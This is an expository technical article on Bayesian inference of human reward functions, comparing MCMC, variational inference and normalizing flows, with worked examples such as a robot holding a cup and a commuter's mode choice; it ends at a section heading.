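# Normalizing flows as approximate posteriors over human reward

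## Inferring reward from behaviour, and why the posterior is intractable

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that infers what a person wants from what the person does, such as which train a commuter takes, how a technician guides a robot's arm across a table, or which of two answers a reader prefers. From this evidence, a program estimates a reward function, which assigns a number to each possible behaviour, with higher numbers for behaviours that suit the person better. When the evidence consists of demonstrations of a task, researchers call the problem inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and finds good behaviour. Stuart Russell introduced the problem under that name in 1998, although control theorists had worked on essentially the same question since the 1960s.

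Bayesian reward learning produces a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single estimate. Outside small problems, nobody can compute this distribution exactly. One candidate for approximating it is a normalizing flow, an invertible, trainable transformation of a simple distribution such as a Gaussian. The main alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms that draw samples from the distribution. Comparing the two requires understanding why the exact distribution is hard to compute, and the difficulty starts with the model of the person.

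### From behaviour to a posterior

Suppose that a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, write the demonstrated motion as a trajectory ξ, the sequence of states through which the robot passes, and its total reward as R(ξ, θ). The reward parameters θ are the unknown numbers that fix what the person is optimizing. Often the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the tilt of the cup and its height above the table, and θ holds the weights. The designer of the robot supplies a prior P(θ), which describes what seems plausible before any demonstration. Bayes' theorem then gives

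P(θ | ξ) = P(ξ | θ) · P(θ) / P(ξ)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over θ after seeing the behaviour. The likelihood P(ξ | θ) is the probability that someone with parameters θ would produce the trajectory ξ. Writing it down requires a theory of how people act on their aims.

The usual theory is the noisily rational model, also known as Boltzmann rationality. People mostly choose well and sometimes err, and the probability of a behaviour grows exponentially with its reward:

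P(ξ | θ) = exp(β · R(ξ, θ)) / Z(θ)

The rationality parameter β ≥ 0 sets how strongly the modelled person favours higher reward. Every trajectory is equally likely at β = 0, and the probability concentrates on the best trajectories as β grows without limit. The denominator Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the model from a person who settles for good enough. Among all choice distributions whose average reward is within a fixed distance of the best, the exponential form has the highest entropy, meaning it assumes the least beyond that requirement.

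They also show how much behaviour fits the formula once one specifies the options from which the person chose. A demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories that the person could have shown. Switching a robot off is a choice between stopping it and letting it carry on. If a person compares two trajectories, the set of options has two members and the formula shrinks to

P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂) = exp(β · R(ξ₁, θ)) / [exp(β · R(ξ₁, θ)) + exp(β · R(ξ₂, θ))]

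This is the Bradley-Terry model, the standard statistical model of paired comparisons. The rewards of the two trajectories affect the choice probability only through their difference. If the rewards differ by 1, the modelled person picks the better trajectory 73% of the time when β = 1 and more than 99% of the time when β = 5.

Every posterior built this way is conditional on the model of the person, and its spread does not include the chance that the model is wrong. Approximating the posterior more accurately, with a flow or any other method, does not correct a wrong model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of behaviour will ever be free of error. Most models assume, for instance, that people discount the future at a constant rate, while behavioural research suggests that they discount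 hyperbolically, steeply at first and then less so. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating β is particularly harmful, which fits the formula because a large β makes a person's slip count as strong evidence about their wishes.

### Why one best guess is not enough

Several rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well. In the noisily rational formula, for example, adding the same amount to the reward of every trajectory multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Doubling every reward and halving β also leaves them unchanged.

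In tasks that unfold over many steps the ambiguity goes much further. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out its exact extent for an agent whose choices in each state follow a softened form of optimal planning, close to the noisily rational model. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and let γ be the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later. Then for any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

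f(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

produces exactly the observed behaviour, where E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states that may come next. The function v is arbitrary. Counting makes the result intuitive: on a board of 64 squares with four possible moves, a reward function has 64 × 4 = 256 numbers, while a complete record of the agent's choice probabilities fixes only 64 × 3 = 192, since the four probabilities at each square add up to one. That leaves 64 free numbers, one per square.

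More demonstrations of the same kind do not help when different reward functions produce the same behaviour. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, built a small environment with four states and three actions, and four reward functions that all lead a noisily rational agent to act identically. Updating the posterior on 500 simulated demonstrations gave no information about which of the four was correct. When the simulated agent was still learning the task, at β = 5, the posterior concentrated on the true reward, because the changes in the agent's behaviour revealed what it was optimizing. Cao and colleagues prove a related result: behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, identifies the reward up to a constant.

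In theory, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that unlimited noisy comparisons between arbitrary fragments of trajectories determine the reward of every transition that can occur. The noise makes this possible because how often a person picks the worse option reveals the size of the difference in reward, whereas choices made without error would reveal only the order. But the theorem assumes infinite data, a known β and noise of exactly the exponential form, and no real data set meets those conditions.

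Ambiguity about the reward is harmless when every reward that fits the data recommends the same actions, because a machine can then use any of them. Skalse and colleagues find that this holds for most sources of data as long as the machine acts in the environment where it learned. In a new environment it can fail badly, since rewards that agreed in the old one may recommend different actions. A posterior preserves this disagreement, which a single best guess would hide. Where the data cannot distinguish two values of θ, their relative probability stays the same as in the prior. The posterior may therefore form a long ridge or several separate peaks, and an approximation has to be able to represent those shapes.

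The spread of the posterior is also useful in practice. With medical decisions in mind, Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it shows which situations have no demonstrations and allows cautious policies that guard against the worst plausible rewards. It can also guide which demonstrations to request. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) let a program choose where a simulated expert would start its next short demonstration, aiming to reduce uncertainty about the reward the most. In gridworlds, where an agent moves square by square on a board, their method did nearly as well over 30 queries as a sampler that needs far more computation. Chan and van der Schaar's method, whose uncertainty estimates were poor in these tests, stopped improving after ten queries. In a simulated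 lunar landing, choosing queries by uncertainty clearly beat choosing them at random.

### Two integrals out of reach

The denominator of the noisily rational model deserves a closer look. For trajectories that vary continuously it is

Z(θ) = ∫ exp(β · R(ξ′, θ)) dξ′

where ξ′ runs over everything the person could have done. This is the normalizing function. It supplies a sense of scale, because a reward of 10 is impressive only if the alternatives would have earned less. A robot arm has a continuum of possible motions, and the integral has no closed form except in toy cases. Discrete actions do not rescue the calculation: four possible moves at each of 50 steps give 4⁵⁰ sequences, about 10³⁰.

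The second integral sits in the denominator of Bayes' theorem. To turn likelihood times prior into a proper distribution one needs

P(ξ) = ∫ P(ξ | θ) · P(θ) dθ

which runs over everything the person could have wanted. When θ has more than a few dimensions this integral too is usually out of reach, and each point at which one evaluates it requires its own Z(θ). Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay (2006), in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions*, coined the term for a posterior in this condition. The two integrals are not equally troublesome. P(ξ) is a single constant, the same for every θ, and it drops out of any comparison between two values of θ. Z(θ) changes with θ and does not drop out.

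How hard Z(θ) is to compute depends on the kind of evidence. For a Bradley-Terry comparison, it is a sum of two terms and easy to compute, so the only intractable part of a posterior learned from comparisons is the posterior's own normalizing constant. Many studies of inverse reinforcement learning, including that of Bajgar and colleagues, model single actions instead of whole trajectories. The denominator then has one term per available action, but each term contains the expected total reward after that action, which requires solving a planning problem again for every θ.

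The normalizing function Z(θ) and normalizing flows are unrelated despite the shared word. Z(θ) is the denominator in a model of human behaviour, and nobody can compute it. A normalizing flow is a model of a distribution, and it is useful because its density is easy to compute. The two appear together only when someone trains a flow to approximate a posterior whose likelihood contains Z(θ), and even then the flow does not calculate Z(θ).

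### The cup

Hoegerman and Losey give an example small enough to calculate by hand, in which neglecting Z(θ) reverses the conclusion. A robot can hold a cup at any angle s from 0 radians (horizontal) to π/2 (vertical). The person demonstrates one angle, and the reward is

R(s, θ) = −5 cos(θ) · (s + 1) − sin(θ) · (π/2 − s)

Suppose θ is either 0 or π/2, with equal prior probability. If θ = 0, the reward reduces to −5(s + 1), which is highest when the cup is horizontal. If θ = π/2, it reduces to −(π/2 − s), which is highest when the cup is vertical. The person shows s = 0, a horizontal cup, and we set β = 1.

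With a single angle in place of a trajectory, both normalizing functions have exact solutions:

Z(0) = ∫ exp(−5(s + 1)) ds = e⁻⁵ · (1 − exp(−5π/2)) / 5 ≈ 0.00135

Z(π/2) = ∫ exp(−(π/2 − s)) ds = 1 − exp(−π/2) ≈ 0.792

with s running from 0 to π/2 in each. The rest is division.

| | θ = 0 (horizontal) | θ = π/2 (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the angle shown, R(0, θ) | −5 | −1.571 |
| Numerator, exp(R) | 0.00674 | 0.208 |
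| Normalizing function, Z(θ) | 0.00135 | 0.792 |
| Likelihood, exp(R) / Z(θ) | 5.00 | 0.262 |

The likelihoods are densities per radian, so they can exceed 1. The prior gives both values of θ equal probability, so the belief in θ = 0 is 5.00 / (5.00 + 0.262) ≈ 0.95, and the robot correctly concludes that the person wants the cup horizontal. If the designer leaves out Z(θ), the belief becomes 0.00674 / (0.00674 + 0.208) ≈ 0.03, and the robot is almost certain that the person doesn't want the cup horizontal.

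This happens because the rewards differ in scale. Even the best angle earns −5 under θ = 0, while the worst angle earns −1.57 under θ = π/2, so the raw numerator is larger for the vertical cup whatever the person does. Without Z(θ), no demonstration could raise the belief in θ = 0 above about 0.03. Repeating the demonstration makes the error larger. With Z(θ), three independent demonstrations of s = 0 raise the odds on the horizontal cup to nearly 7,000 to 1, from about 19 to 1 after one demonstration. Without Z(θ), the odds against that cup grow from about 31 to 1 to more than 29,000 to 1. Hoegerman and Losey prove that leaving Z(θ) out is harmless only when it has the same value for every θ, which is not the case in most robot tasks.

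### Sampling and optimization

MCMC avoids the integral over θ by never computing the posterior as a whole. It wanders through the possible values of θ in such a way that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, and the list of visited values then serves as a sample. The best-known version is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. From the current value θ it proposes a nearby value θ′, accepts the move with probability

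min{1, P(θ′ | D) / P(θ | D)}

where D is the set of demonstrations, and otherwise stays where it is. (This form assumes that a proposal from θ to θ′ is as likely as the reverse.) The constant P(D) appears above and below the line and cancels. With K independent demonstrations, however, the ratio still contains the factor (Z(θ) / Z(θ′))ᴷ, and *Bayesian computation for statistical models with intractable normalizing constants* (2008) notes that the acceptance probability is for that reason impossible to calculate. In the cup example, a correct sampler at θ = 0 would accept a move to θ = π/2 about one time in nineteen; without Z(θ) it would accept every time. Special algorithms exist for this situation, among them double Metropolis-Hastings, which cancels Z(θ) with the help of a simulated demonstration. Cost is the other difficulty. Where the likelihood requires planning, each proposed θ brings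 a new planning problem, and Chan and van der Schaar observe that with deep networks one such solution can take hours and a sampler needs thousands.

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimization. One picks a family of manageable distributions q(θ), for instance all Gaussians, and adjusts q until it lies as close as possible to the posterior. The usual measure of distance is the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under q of log q(θ) − log P(θ | D), which is zero only if the two distributions coincide. That expression contains the unknown posterior, so in practice one maximizes another quantity, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

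ELBO = E_q[log P(D | θ)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term of the ELBO is larger when q favours values of θ that explain the behaviour, and the second penalizes departures from the prior. The ELBO and the reverse KL divergence add up to log P(D), which does not depend on q, so raising the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount, and P(D) never has to be computed. However, for K demonstrations under the noisily rational model, log P(D | θ) contains the term −K · log Z(θ), and the optimizer needs its value or at least its gradient. Like MCMC, variational inference deals with the integral over θ, but the user still has to handle the integral over behaviour in Z(θ) separately.

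Variational inference gives up the guarantee that more computing time brings the answer closer to the true posterior, since q can never leave its family. How much accuracy this loses varies a good deal with the design. Bajgar and colleagues compared two variational methods with a long MCMC run on 100 random gridworlds, each with five short demonstrations from a simulated expert. Their own method uses correlated Gaussians, and its 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, against 89% for MCMC. Chan and van der Schaar's method also uses Gaussians but ties them to a single estimate of the value of each action, and its intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time. Bajgar and colleagues' method was still weaker than MCMC in the tails. When the task was to plan for the worst tenth of plausible rewards, its policies scored about 50, compared with 62 for those from MCMC.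 Neither variational method uses a flow, which would replace the Gaussian with a distribution that can bend, skew or stretch to fit the posterior.

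## How a normalizing flow represents and learns a posterior

A Gaussian can shift, widen and tilt, but it is always symmetric with a single peak. A normalizing flow can represent other shapes by transforming a simple base distribution, usually a standard normal with as many dimensions as θ. A program draws a vector z from the base distribution and passes it through an invertible, differentiable function T with trainable parameters φ. The output θ = T(z) is a draw from the approximate posterior q(θ). Because T is invertible, the program can also compute the exact density q(θ) at any θ, which training requires.

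*Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) traces the name to a 2013 paper by Tabak and Turner. "Flow" refers to the path samples take as successive transformations move them away from the base distribution, and "normalizing" refers to the reverse path, which turns them back into normally distributed samples. Rezende and Mohamed (2015), in *Variational Inference with Normalizing Flows*, brought the idea into variational inference because simpler families of distributions often understate the spread of a posterior. Most research on these methods concerns flows in general, with applications from images to clinical trials, rather than human reward.

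### The change of variables

Suppose first that θ is a single number and T is increasing. A narrow interval of width dz around z holds probability p₀(z) dz, where p₀ is the base density. T moves this interval to one around θ with width T′(z) dz, and the probability inside stays the same. Equating the two amounts gives

q(θ) = p₀(z) / T′(z), with z = T⁻¹(θ)

Where T stretches the line, the same probability covers more ground and the density falls. Where T compresses it, the density rises.

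The function θ = exp(z) is a natural choice for a reward weight that has to be positive, such as the penalty for tilting a full cup. Inverting it at θ = 2 gives z = log 2 ≈ 0.693. If z is standard normal, its density there is about 0.314, and the slope of exp(z) is 2, so the density of θ is q(2) ≈ 0.314 / 2 ≈ 0.157. Without dividing by the slope, q would not be a density, because the area under its curve would be about 1.65 instead of 1.

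When θ has d dimensions, the slope becomes the determinant of the Jacobian J_T(z), the matrix of all partial derivatives of T. Its absolute value is the factor by which T expands or shrinks a small volume around z:

q(θ) = p₀(z) / |det J_T(z)|

One simple function rarely bends a Gaussian enough, so designers chain several, T = T_L ∘ … ∘ T₁. A chain of invertible functions is itself invertible, and the volume factors multiply. With z₀ the starting point and z_l the point after l layers,

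log q(θ) = log p₀(z₀) − Σ log |det J of T_l at z_{l−1}|

where the sum runs over the L layers. The cost therefore grows only in proportion to their number.

In principle, a flow can match almost any smooth posterior. Papamakarios and colleagues prove this for densities that are positive everywhere and have differentiable conditional probabilities. Their construction passes the first coordinate through its cumulative distribution function, the second through its cumulative distribution function given the first, and so on, which turns the target into a uniform distribution on a cube. Reversing the construction for any other such density maps the cube to that density, so the two maps together turn one density into the other. The proof shows that a suitable T exists, but not that training will find it.

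### Layers, and what each makes cheap

For an arbitrary T, computing the determinant takes on the order of d³ operations. Practical layers avoid this by restricting the form of T. Rezende and Mohamed used planar layers, which push every point along one fixed direction by an amount that depends on its position along another. The determinant then takes on the order of d operations, but each layer can reshape the distribution only a little, so a complicated posterior needs many layers.

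An autoregressive layer handles the coordinates in order. In its simplest form it computes

θᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢ · zᵢ, with σᵢ > 0

where a neural network sets the shift μᵢ and the scale σᵢ from the coordinates before i. Since no coordinate depends on later ones, the Jacobian has only zeros on one side of its diagonal, and its determinant is the product of the scales σᵢ.

For example, such a layer can produce two reward weights, θ₁ = z₁ and θ₂ = θ₁² + 0.5 · z₂, with determinant 0.5. At the point (1, 1) we have z = (1, 0), and the density is 0.242 × 0.399 / 0.5 ≈ 0.193. By symmetry the density at (−1, 1) is the same. Halfway between them, at (0, 1), z is (0, 2) and the density drops to about 0.043. In a Gaussian, the density halfway between two equally probable points is always higher than at the points themselves. The layer has bent the Gaussian base density into a curved ridge, one of the shapes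 that ambiguous behaviour can produce.

The network can take the earlier coordinates from either the layer's inputs or its outputs, and this choice determines whether sampling or density evaluation is faster. A masked autoregressive flow uses the outputs θ₁, …, θᵢ₋₁. Given a complete θ, it computes all the shifts and scales, and therefore the density, in one pass. Drawing a new θ takes d passes, because the network needs each coordinate to compute the next. An inverse autoregressive flow uses the inputs z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁, so it draws a sample in one pass but takes d passes to evaluate the density at a θ it did not generate. Evaluating the density of its own samples takes little extra computation, because z is already known.

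Coupling layers make both operations fast. They split the coordinates into two groups, copy one group unchanged, and shift and scale the other by amounts that depend only on the copied group. The curved ridge above is an example. The layer is easy to invert because the copied group appears unchanged in the output, so the shift and scale can be recomputed from it and undone. This restriction makes each layer less expressive, so designers stack several and shuffle the coordinates between layers so that every coordinate gets transformed.

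If the input is Gaussian, a single shift-and-scale layer leaves each coordinate Gaussian given the earlier ones. A spline layer replaces the straight line μᵢ + σᵢ · zᵢ with an increasing curve, so a single layer can give a coordinate's distribution two peaks. The curve is made of segments, each with an exact formula for its inverse. It is as fast to invert as to evaluate, and it works in both autoregressive and coupling layers.

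| Layer | Drawing a new θ | Density at a given θ |
|---|---|---|
| Masked autoregressive | d network passes | one pass |
| Inverse autoregressive | one pass | d passes, or one for its own samples |
| Coupling | one pass | one pass |
| Spline | as in the layer that contains it | as in the layer that contains it |

For a robot with three reward weights the factor d hardly matters. It becomes important when θ holds hundreds of numbers.

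Recent designs mainly aim at larger problems. TARFlow, an autoregressive flow from 2025, keeps the shift-and-scale formula and computes the shifts and scales with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. *Normalizing Flow Maps* (Ruscio, Hitge and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the current way to scale flows up. Its drawback is that users add noise to the data to keep training stable, so the exact densities are for the noisy data rather than the original data. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes the same limitation in the likelihoods of its TARFlow-style model, which predicts video-game frames and robot camera images.

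Flow matching replaces the flow's layers with a learned velocity. Training takes a data point θ and a base sample z, mixes them in random proportion as (1 − t)θ + tz, and teaches a network to predict the difference z − θ from the mixture and t. This prediction is the velocity. To generate a sample, a program starts at a random z and follows the velocities back to t = 0 by solving a differential equation. Training involves no determinants and puts no restrictions on the network, but evaluating a density takes a lot of computation because it means adding up volume changes along the entire path. Ruscio and colleagues try to combine the advantages of both approaches by using invertible maps between any two points in time. On two standard sets of images, they report better samples than other flows of the same size, with exact densities for the clean data. Images have far more dimensions than most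 rewards. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288, compared with ten for a reward with ten features.

### Training with a likelihood: the ELBO

To turn a flow into a posterior, one has to choose φ so that q(θ) comes close to P(θ | D). When the likelihood is available, the usual objective is the ELBO. Substituting the flow's density into its definition gives

ELBO(φ) = E_z[ log P(D | T(z)) + log P(T(z)) + log |det J_T(z)| ] + constant

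The average is over the base distribution, and the constant is its entropy, which does not depend on φ. One training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of vectors z from the base distribution.
2. Compute θ = T(z) for each, along with the log determinant.
3. Evaluate the log-likelihood of the person's behaviour and the log prior at each θ.
4. Average the three terms, differentiate with respect to φ, and move φ uphill.

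The first two terms concentrate the samples around the most probable rewards, while the third, the determinant term, keeps them spread out. In one dimension with T(z) = μ + σz, the third term is log σ, which favors a wide distribution. Without it, training would shrink σ to zero and place all the probability on the single best θ.

Differentiating the average is straightforward because the random part, z, does not depend on φ. The gradient passes through T to the likelihood, and Rezende and Mohamed note that this estimator has the lowest variance among competing estimators for continuous variables. It requires a log-likelihood that is differentiable in θ. *Normalizing Flow Regression for Bayesian Inference with Offline Likelihood Evaluations* (2025) states that when the likelihood is a black box, gradient estimates can become so noisy that training takes many evaluations, and that if each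 evaluation takes a lot of computation, both variational inference and MCMC may be infeasible.

Maximizing the ELBO minimizes the reverse KL divergence, as it does for any other family q. Training uses T only in the forward direction, from z to θ, so inverse autoregressive and coupling layers are good choices.

### Training without a likelihood: neural posterior estimation

Neural posterior estimation uses a simulator in place of the likelihood. Here the simulator is a program that produces the behaviour of a person with given reward parameters. The flow becomes conditional, meaning that its shifts, scales or spline curves depend on the behaviour D as well as on z, so it represents a different distribution q(θ | D) for every D. The procedure has three steps.

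1. Draw many values of θ from the prior, and simulate behaviour D for each.
2. Adjust φ to maximize the sum of log q(θ | D) over the simulated pairs.
3. Feed the real person's behaviour into the trained network and read off the posterior.

At no point does anyone show the network a posterior, so it may seem surprising that it learns one. The reason lies in the identity

E_D[ KL(P(θ | D) ‖ q(θ | D)) ] = −E_{θ,D}[ log q(θ | D) ] + constant

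in which the constant again does not involve φ. Raising the average log density of the true θ thus lowers the forward KL divergence between the posterior and the flow, averaged over all the behaviour that the simulator produces. With enough pairs and a flexible enough flow, the best achievable q(θ | D) is the posterior itself.

Suppose a program simulates 100,000 people who want the cup from the previous section horizontal (θ = 0) and 100,000 who want it vertical (θ = π/2). Each person shows one angle, chosen according to the noisily rational model with β = 1. Among those whose angle lies within 0.01 radians of horizontal, about 4,880 have θ = 0 and 260 have θ = π/2. The proportion with θ = 0 is 0.95, so counting gives the same answer as the exact calculation without computing Z(θ). A conditional flow generalizes the count to continuous θ and to behaviour that never repeats exactly.

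Training evaluates the flow's density at values of θ drawn from the prior, so masked autoregressive and coupling layers suit it best. Zaballa and Hui (2025), in *Optimizing Likelihoods via Mutual Information*, call conditional flows the workhorse of simulation-based inference, the wider field this method belongs to. *Fuse It or Lose It* (2023) lists diffusion models, flow matching and consistency models as alternatives, but mostly uses flows because they are simple to train and draw posterior samples in a single pass.

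An imperfect flow trained with reverse KL tends to miss separate peaks in the posterior, while one trained with forward KL tends to cover them too broadly.

### Paying once for many people

A flow fitted to one person's data with the ELBO has to be retrained for the next person. Amortized inference avoids this by training a single conditional flow and reusing it for everyone. Neural posterior estimation already does this. A flow trained with the ELBO can also be amortized if it takes D as an input and training averages the objective over many people's data. Rezende and Mohamed used a shared network of this kind, which they call an inference network. People differ in how many demonstrations they give, so in practice a second network often condenses each person's behaviour into a fixed-length vector for the flow to take as input.

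Amortization can save a lot of computing time per person. In *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation*, Huang, Lee and He (2026) trained a network to combine small clinical studies with data from earlier ones. It produced a posterior in about 8 milliseconds per data set, roughly a thousand times faster than the MCMC methods they compared it with. Their network outputs a Gaussian, so the result is evidence for amortization but not for flows. At that ratio, an MCMC run takes about 8 seconds, so if simulation and training took an hour, the network would begin to save time overall after about 450 data sets. For a household robot with one owner, MCMC would take far less time in total.

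An amortized approximation is also valid only for the kinds of data that the training simulations cover, as Huang and colleagues point out. If a real person behaves in a way that no simulated person did, the network will still return a distribution, but its training gives no evidence that the distribution is accurate.

When only one person's posterior is needed, a sequential version of the method runs the simulations in rounds. *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026) describes it for simulations of many interacting individuals. The first round draws θ from the prior. Later rounds draw it from the current estimate of the posterior for the observed data, so fewer simulations go to values of θ that could not have produced those data. Because these later draws no longer follow the prior, the training objective needs a correction. The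 finished network is reliable only near the observed data.

### What Z(θ) does to the ELBO

Both methods dispose of the integral over θ, but the integral over behaviour in Z(θ) survives in each. In the ELBO it sits in the term −K · log Z(θ), whose derivative gradient-based training needs. Differentiating under the integral sign gives

∇ log Z(θ) = (1 / Z(θ)) · ∫ β · ∇R(ξ′, θ) · exp(β · R(ξ′, θ)) dξ′ = β · E[∇R(ξ′, θ)]

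where ξ′ follows the behaviour model itself, the noisily rational distribution with parameters θ. Each demonstration therefore contributes

∇ log P(ξ | θ) = β · (∇R(ξ, θ) − E[∇R(ξ′, θ)])

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∇R is the list of features. Training then raises a feature's weight when the person's behavior shows more of that feature than a simulated person with parameters θ would show on average.

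In the cup example, the second term changes the direction of learning. At θ = π/2, the derivative of the reward with respect to θ is 5(s + 1). The person showed a horizontal cup, so without Z(θ) the gradient is +5 and training keeps θ at the vertical end. A simulated person who wants the cup vertical shows an angle of 0.98 radians on average, so the expected derivative is about 9.9. Subtracting this gives a gradient of −4.9, which correctly moves θ towards the horizontal.

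This form replaces Z(θ) with an average over simulated behaviour. *A Stein Gradient Descent Approach for Doubly Intractable Distributions* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses the same identity for statistical models of networks, images and counts, and estimates the average from m simulated data sets. Because the average depends on θ and the flow proposes new values of θ at every step, the average must be estimated again each time. Ten thousand steps with 16 values of θ each, and 100 trajectories per value, would require 16 million simulated trajectories. Samplers also need repeated simulation. *Noisy Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for doubly-intractable distributions* (2017) simulates from the likelihood model to estimate both the gradient and the ratio of normalizing functions in the acceptance step.

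Reusing old simulations lowers the bill. If the trajectories y₁, …, y_m came from the behaviour model at some other value ψ, one can still estimate the average at θ by giving y_k a weight proportional to

exp(β · (R(y_k, θ) − R(y_k, ψ)))

and dividing the weights by their sum. This is self-normalized importance sampling. It works when ψ is close to θ and degrades quickly with distance. In the cup example, 1,000 angles simulated at ψ = 0 and reweighted for θ = π/2 are worth only eight or nine independent draws, since people who want a horizontal cup almost never show the angles that matter. Tan and Friel (2018), in *Bayesian variational inference for exponential random graph models*, therefore monitor how many draws the weighted sample is worth and simulate afresh when the number falls too low. They maximize the ELBO for statistical models of social networks with gradients they describe as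 "biased but consistent", meaning that the error disappears as m grows. Lee and colleagues adopt the same rule, and judge Tan and Friel's method extremely fast but in need of considerable tuning. Tan and Friel fit Gaussians, and Lee and colleagues move a cloud of points towards the posterior, so neither tests a flow. The estimate would enter a flow's gradient in the same way, through the chain rule.

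Inserting an estimate Ẑ of Z(θ) from sampled trajectories into the ELBO biases the ELBO upward, even if Ẑ is correct on average. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of log Ẑ lies below log Z(θ), and the term −log Ẑ is too high on average. For example, if Ẑ is equally likely to be half or one and a half times the true value, the average of log Ẑ falls short by 0.144. With 20 demonstrations, the log-likelihood is then too high by about 2.9 on average, as if the behaviour were 18 times as probable as it is.

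The estimated objective may now exceed log P(D), so it is no longer a lower bound. The error also varies with θ, because the estimate is noisier for some rewards than for others, and training will favour rewards for which Ẑ is inaccurate. Differentiating log Ẑ doesn't help, because the result is again a self-normalized importance estimate, which is biased. Exact samples from the behaviour model at the current θ give an unbiased gradient, so training can then optimize the true ELBO, although its value remains unknown.

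### What Z(θ) does to neural posterior estimation

The objective of neural posterior estimation contains only the flow's own density, so it never involves Z(θ). Statisticians recognized that simulation could avoid this term well before neural networks were used for the task. *On Russian Roulette Estimates for Bayesian Inference with Doubly-Intractable Likelihoods* (2013) notes that simulation-based techniques remain available when the normalizing term is the only part of a likelihood that can't be computed. But each training pair requires sampling behaviour from exp(β · R(ξ, θ)) / Z(θ), and for whole trajectories this may be as hard as computing Z(θ). *Bayesian computation for statistical models with intractable normalizing constants* notes that perfect sampling is often impossible or very computationally demanding for such models.

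MCMC can draw the trajectories without computing Z(θ), which is constant for a fixed θ and so cancels when the sampler compares two trajectories. *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* makes the same point about sampling data for known parameters. The simulator then has to run a Markov chain over trajectories for every pair in the training set. If the chains stop too early, the simulated people no longer follow the noisily rational model, and the network learns the posterior for whatever behaviour the unfinished chains produce. The training objective doesn't reveal this error, because the flow may fit the faulty pairs well.

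How serious the problem is depends on the evidence. When a person chooses from a short list, neural posterior estimation can simulate a choice with one random number, but the ELBO works just as well. When a model treats a demonstration as a series of single actions, simulating it is easy once the planning problem for that θ has been solved. Neural posterior estimation can solve these problems in advance, in parallel, and reuse the results for every later person, whereas training with the ELBO requires solving new ones at each step. When the evidence is whole trajectories of a robot arm, neither method avoids the integral over behaviour, because both need simulated trajectories, the ELBO to estimate a gradient and neural posterior estimation as training data.

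A flow can also model the behaviour instead of the reward. Zaballa and Hui describe this variant, neural likelihood estimation, in which a conditional flow learns P(ξ | θ) from simulated pairs of θ and ξ. A flow's density integrates to one by construction, so a user can pass the learned likelihood to MCMC or the ELBO without computing Z(θ). Training the flow still requires a source of simulated trajectories.

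## Consumer and travel choices: flow posteriors in the mixed logit model

A commuter who can drive, take the train or walk has three options, so the normalizing function Z(θ) is a sum of three terms. Economists call these discrete choice problems and have used them to estimate people's tastes since the 1970s. Only the posterior over tastes is hard to compute, so this is the simplest setting for testing what a flow adds. The experiments concern human reward directly, though most of the people in them are simulated.

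### A choice from a short list

Suppose that each minute of travel lowers the commuter's utility by 0.1 and each pound spent lowers it by 0.5. Driving takes 20 minutes and costs £5, the train takes 35 minutes and costs £3, and walking takes an hour and costs nothing. The utilities are −4.5, −5 and −6. With β = 1, Z(θ) = e⁻⁴·⁵ + e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.0203, and the commuter has a 55% chance of driving, a 33% chance of taking the train and a 12% chance of walking.

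Economists call reward utility. Here the features are time and fare, and their two weights are the reward parameters θ. The ratio of the weights gives the amount this commuter would pay to save time, which is £0.20 a minute, or £12 an hour. Choice probabilities depend on β and θ only through their product, so economists fix β at 1, and a person who chooses more consistently gets larger weights.

The mixed logit model lets tastes differ between people. Rodrigues (2020), in *Scaling Bayesian inference of mixed multinomial logit models to very large datasets*, uses a standard version in which person n gets from option j on occasion t the utility

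U = α · a + θₙ · x + noise

where a and x are lists of the option's features. The weights α are the same for everyone, while θₙ holds the individual taste parameters. If the noise is independent across options and follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, a person who always picks the highest U chooses with exactly the noisily rational probabilities. Individual tastes come from a population distribution,

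θₙ ~ N(ζ, Ω)

with mean ζ and covariance Ω, which records how much tastes vary and which of them go together. The analyst puts priors on α, ζ and Ω.

The probability of one person's choices, given the population, is an integral over every taste that person might have:

P(choices of n | α, ζ, Ω) = ∫ P(choices of n | α, θₙ) · N(θₙ; ζ, Ω) dθₙ

This has no closed form. The full posterior covers α, ζ, Ω and all the θₙ together, so with 50,000 people and five individual tastes each, it has more than 250,000 dimensions. Estimating everything jointly lets each person's choices inform the estimates for others. The posterior for someone with only five recorded choices leans towards the population mean, which everyone's choices help to determine.

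### How far Gaussians get

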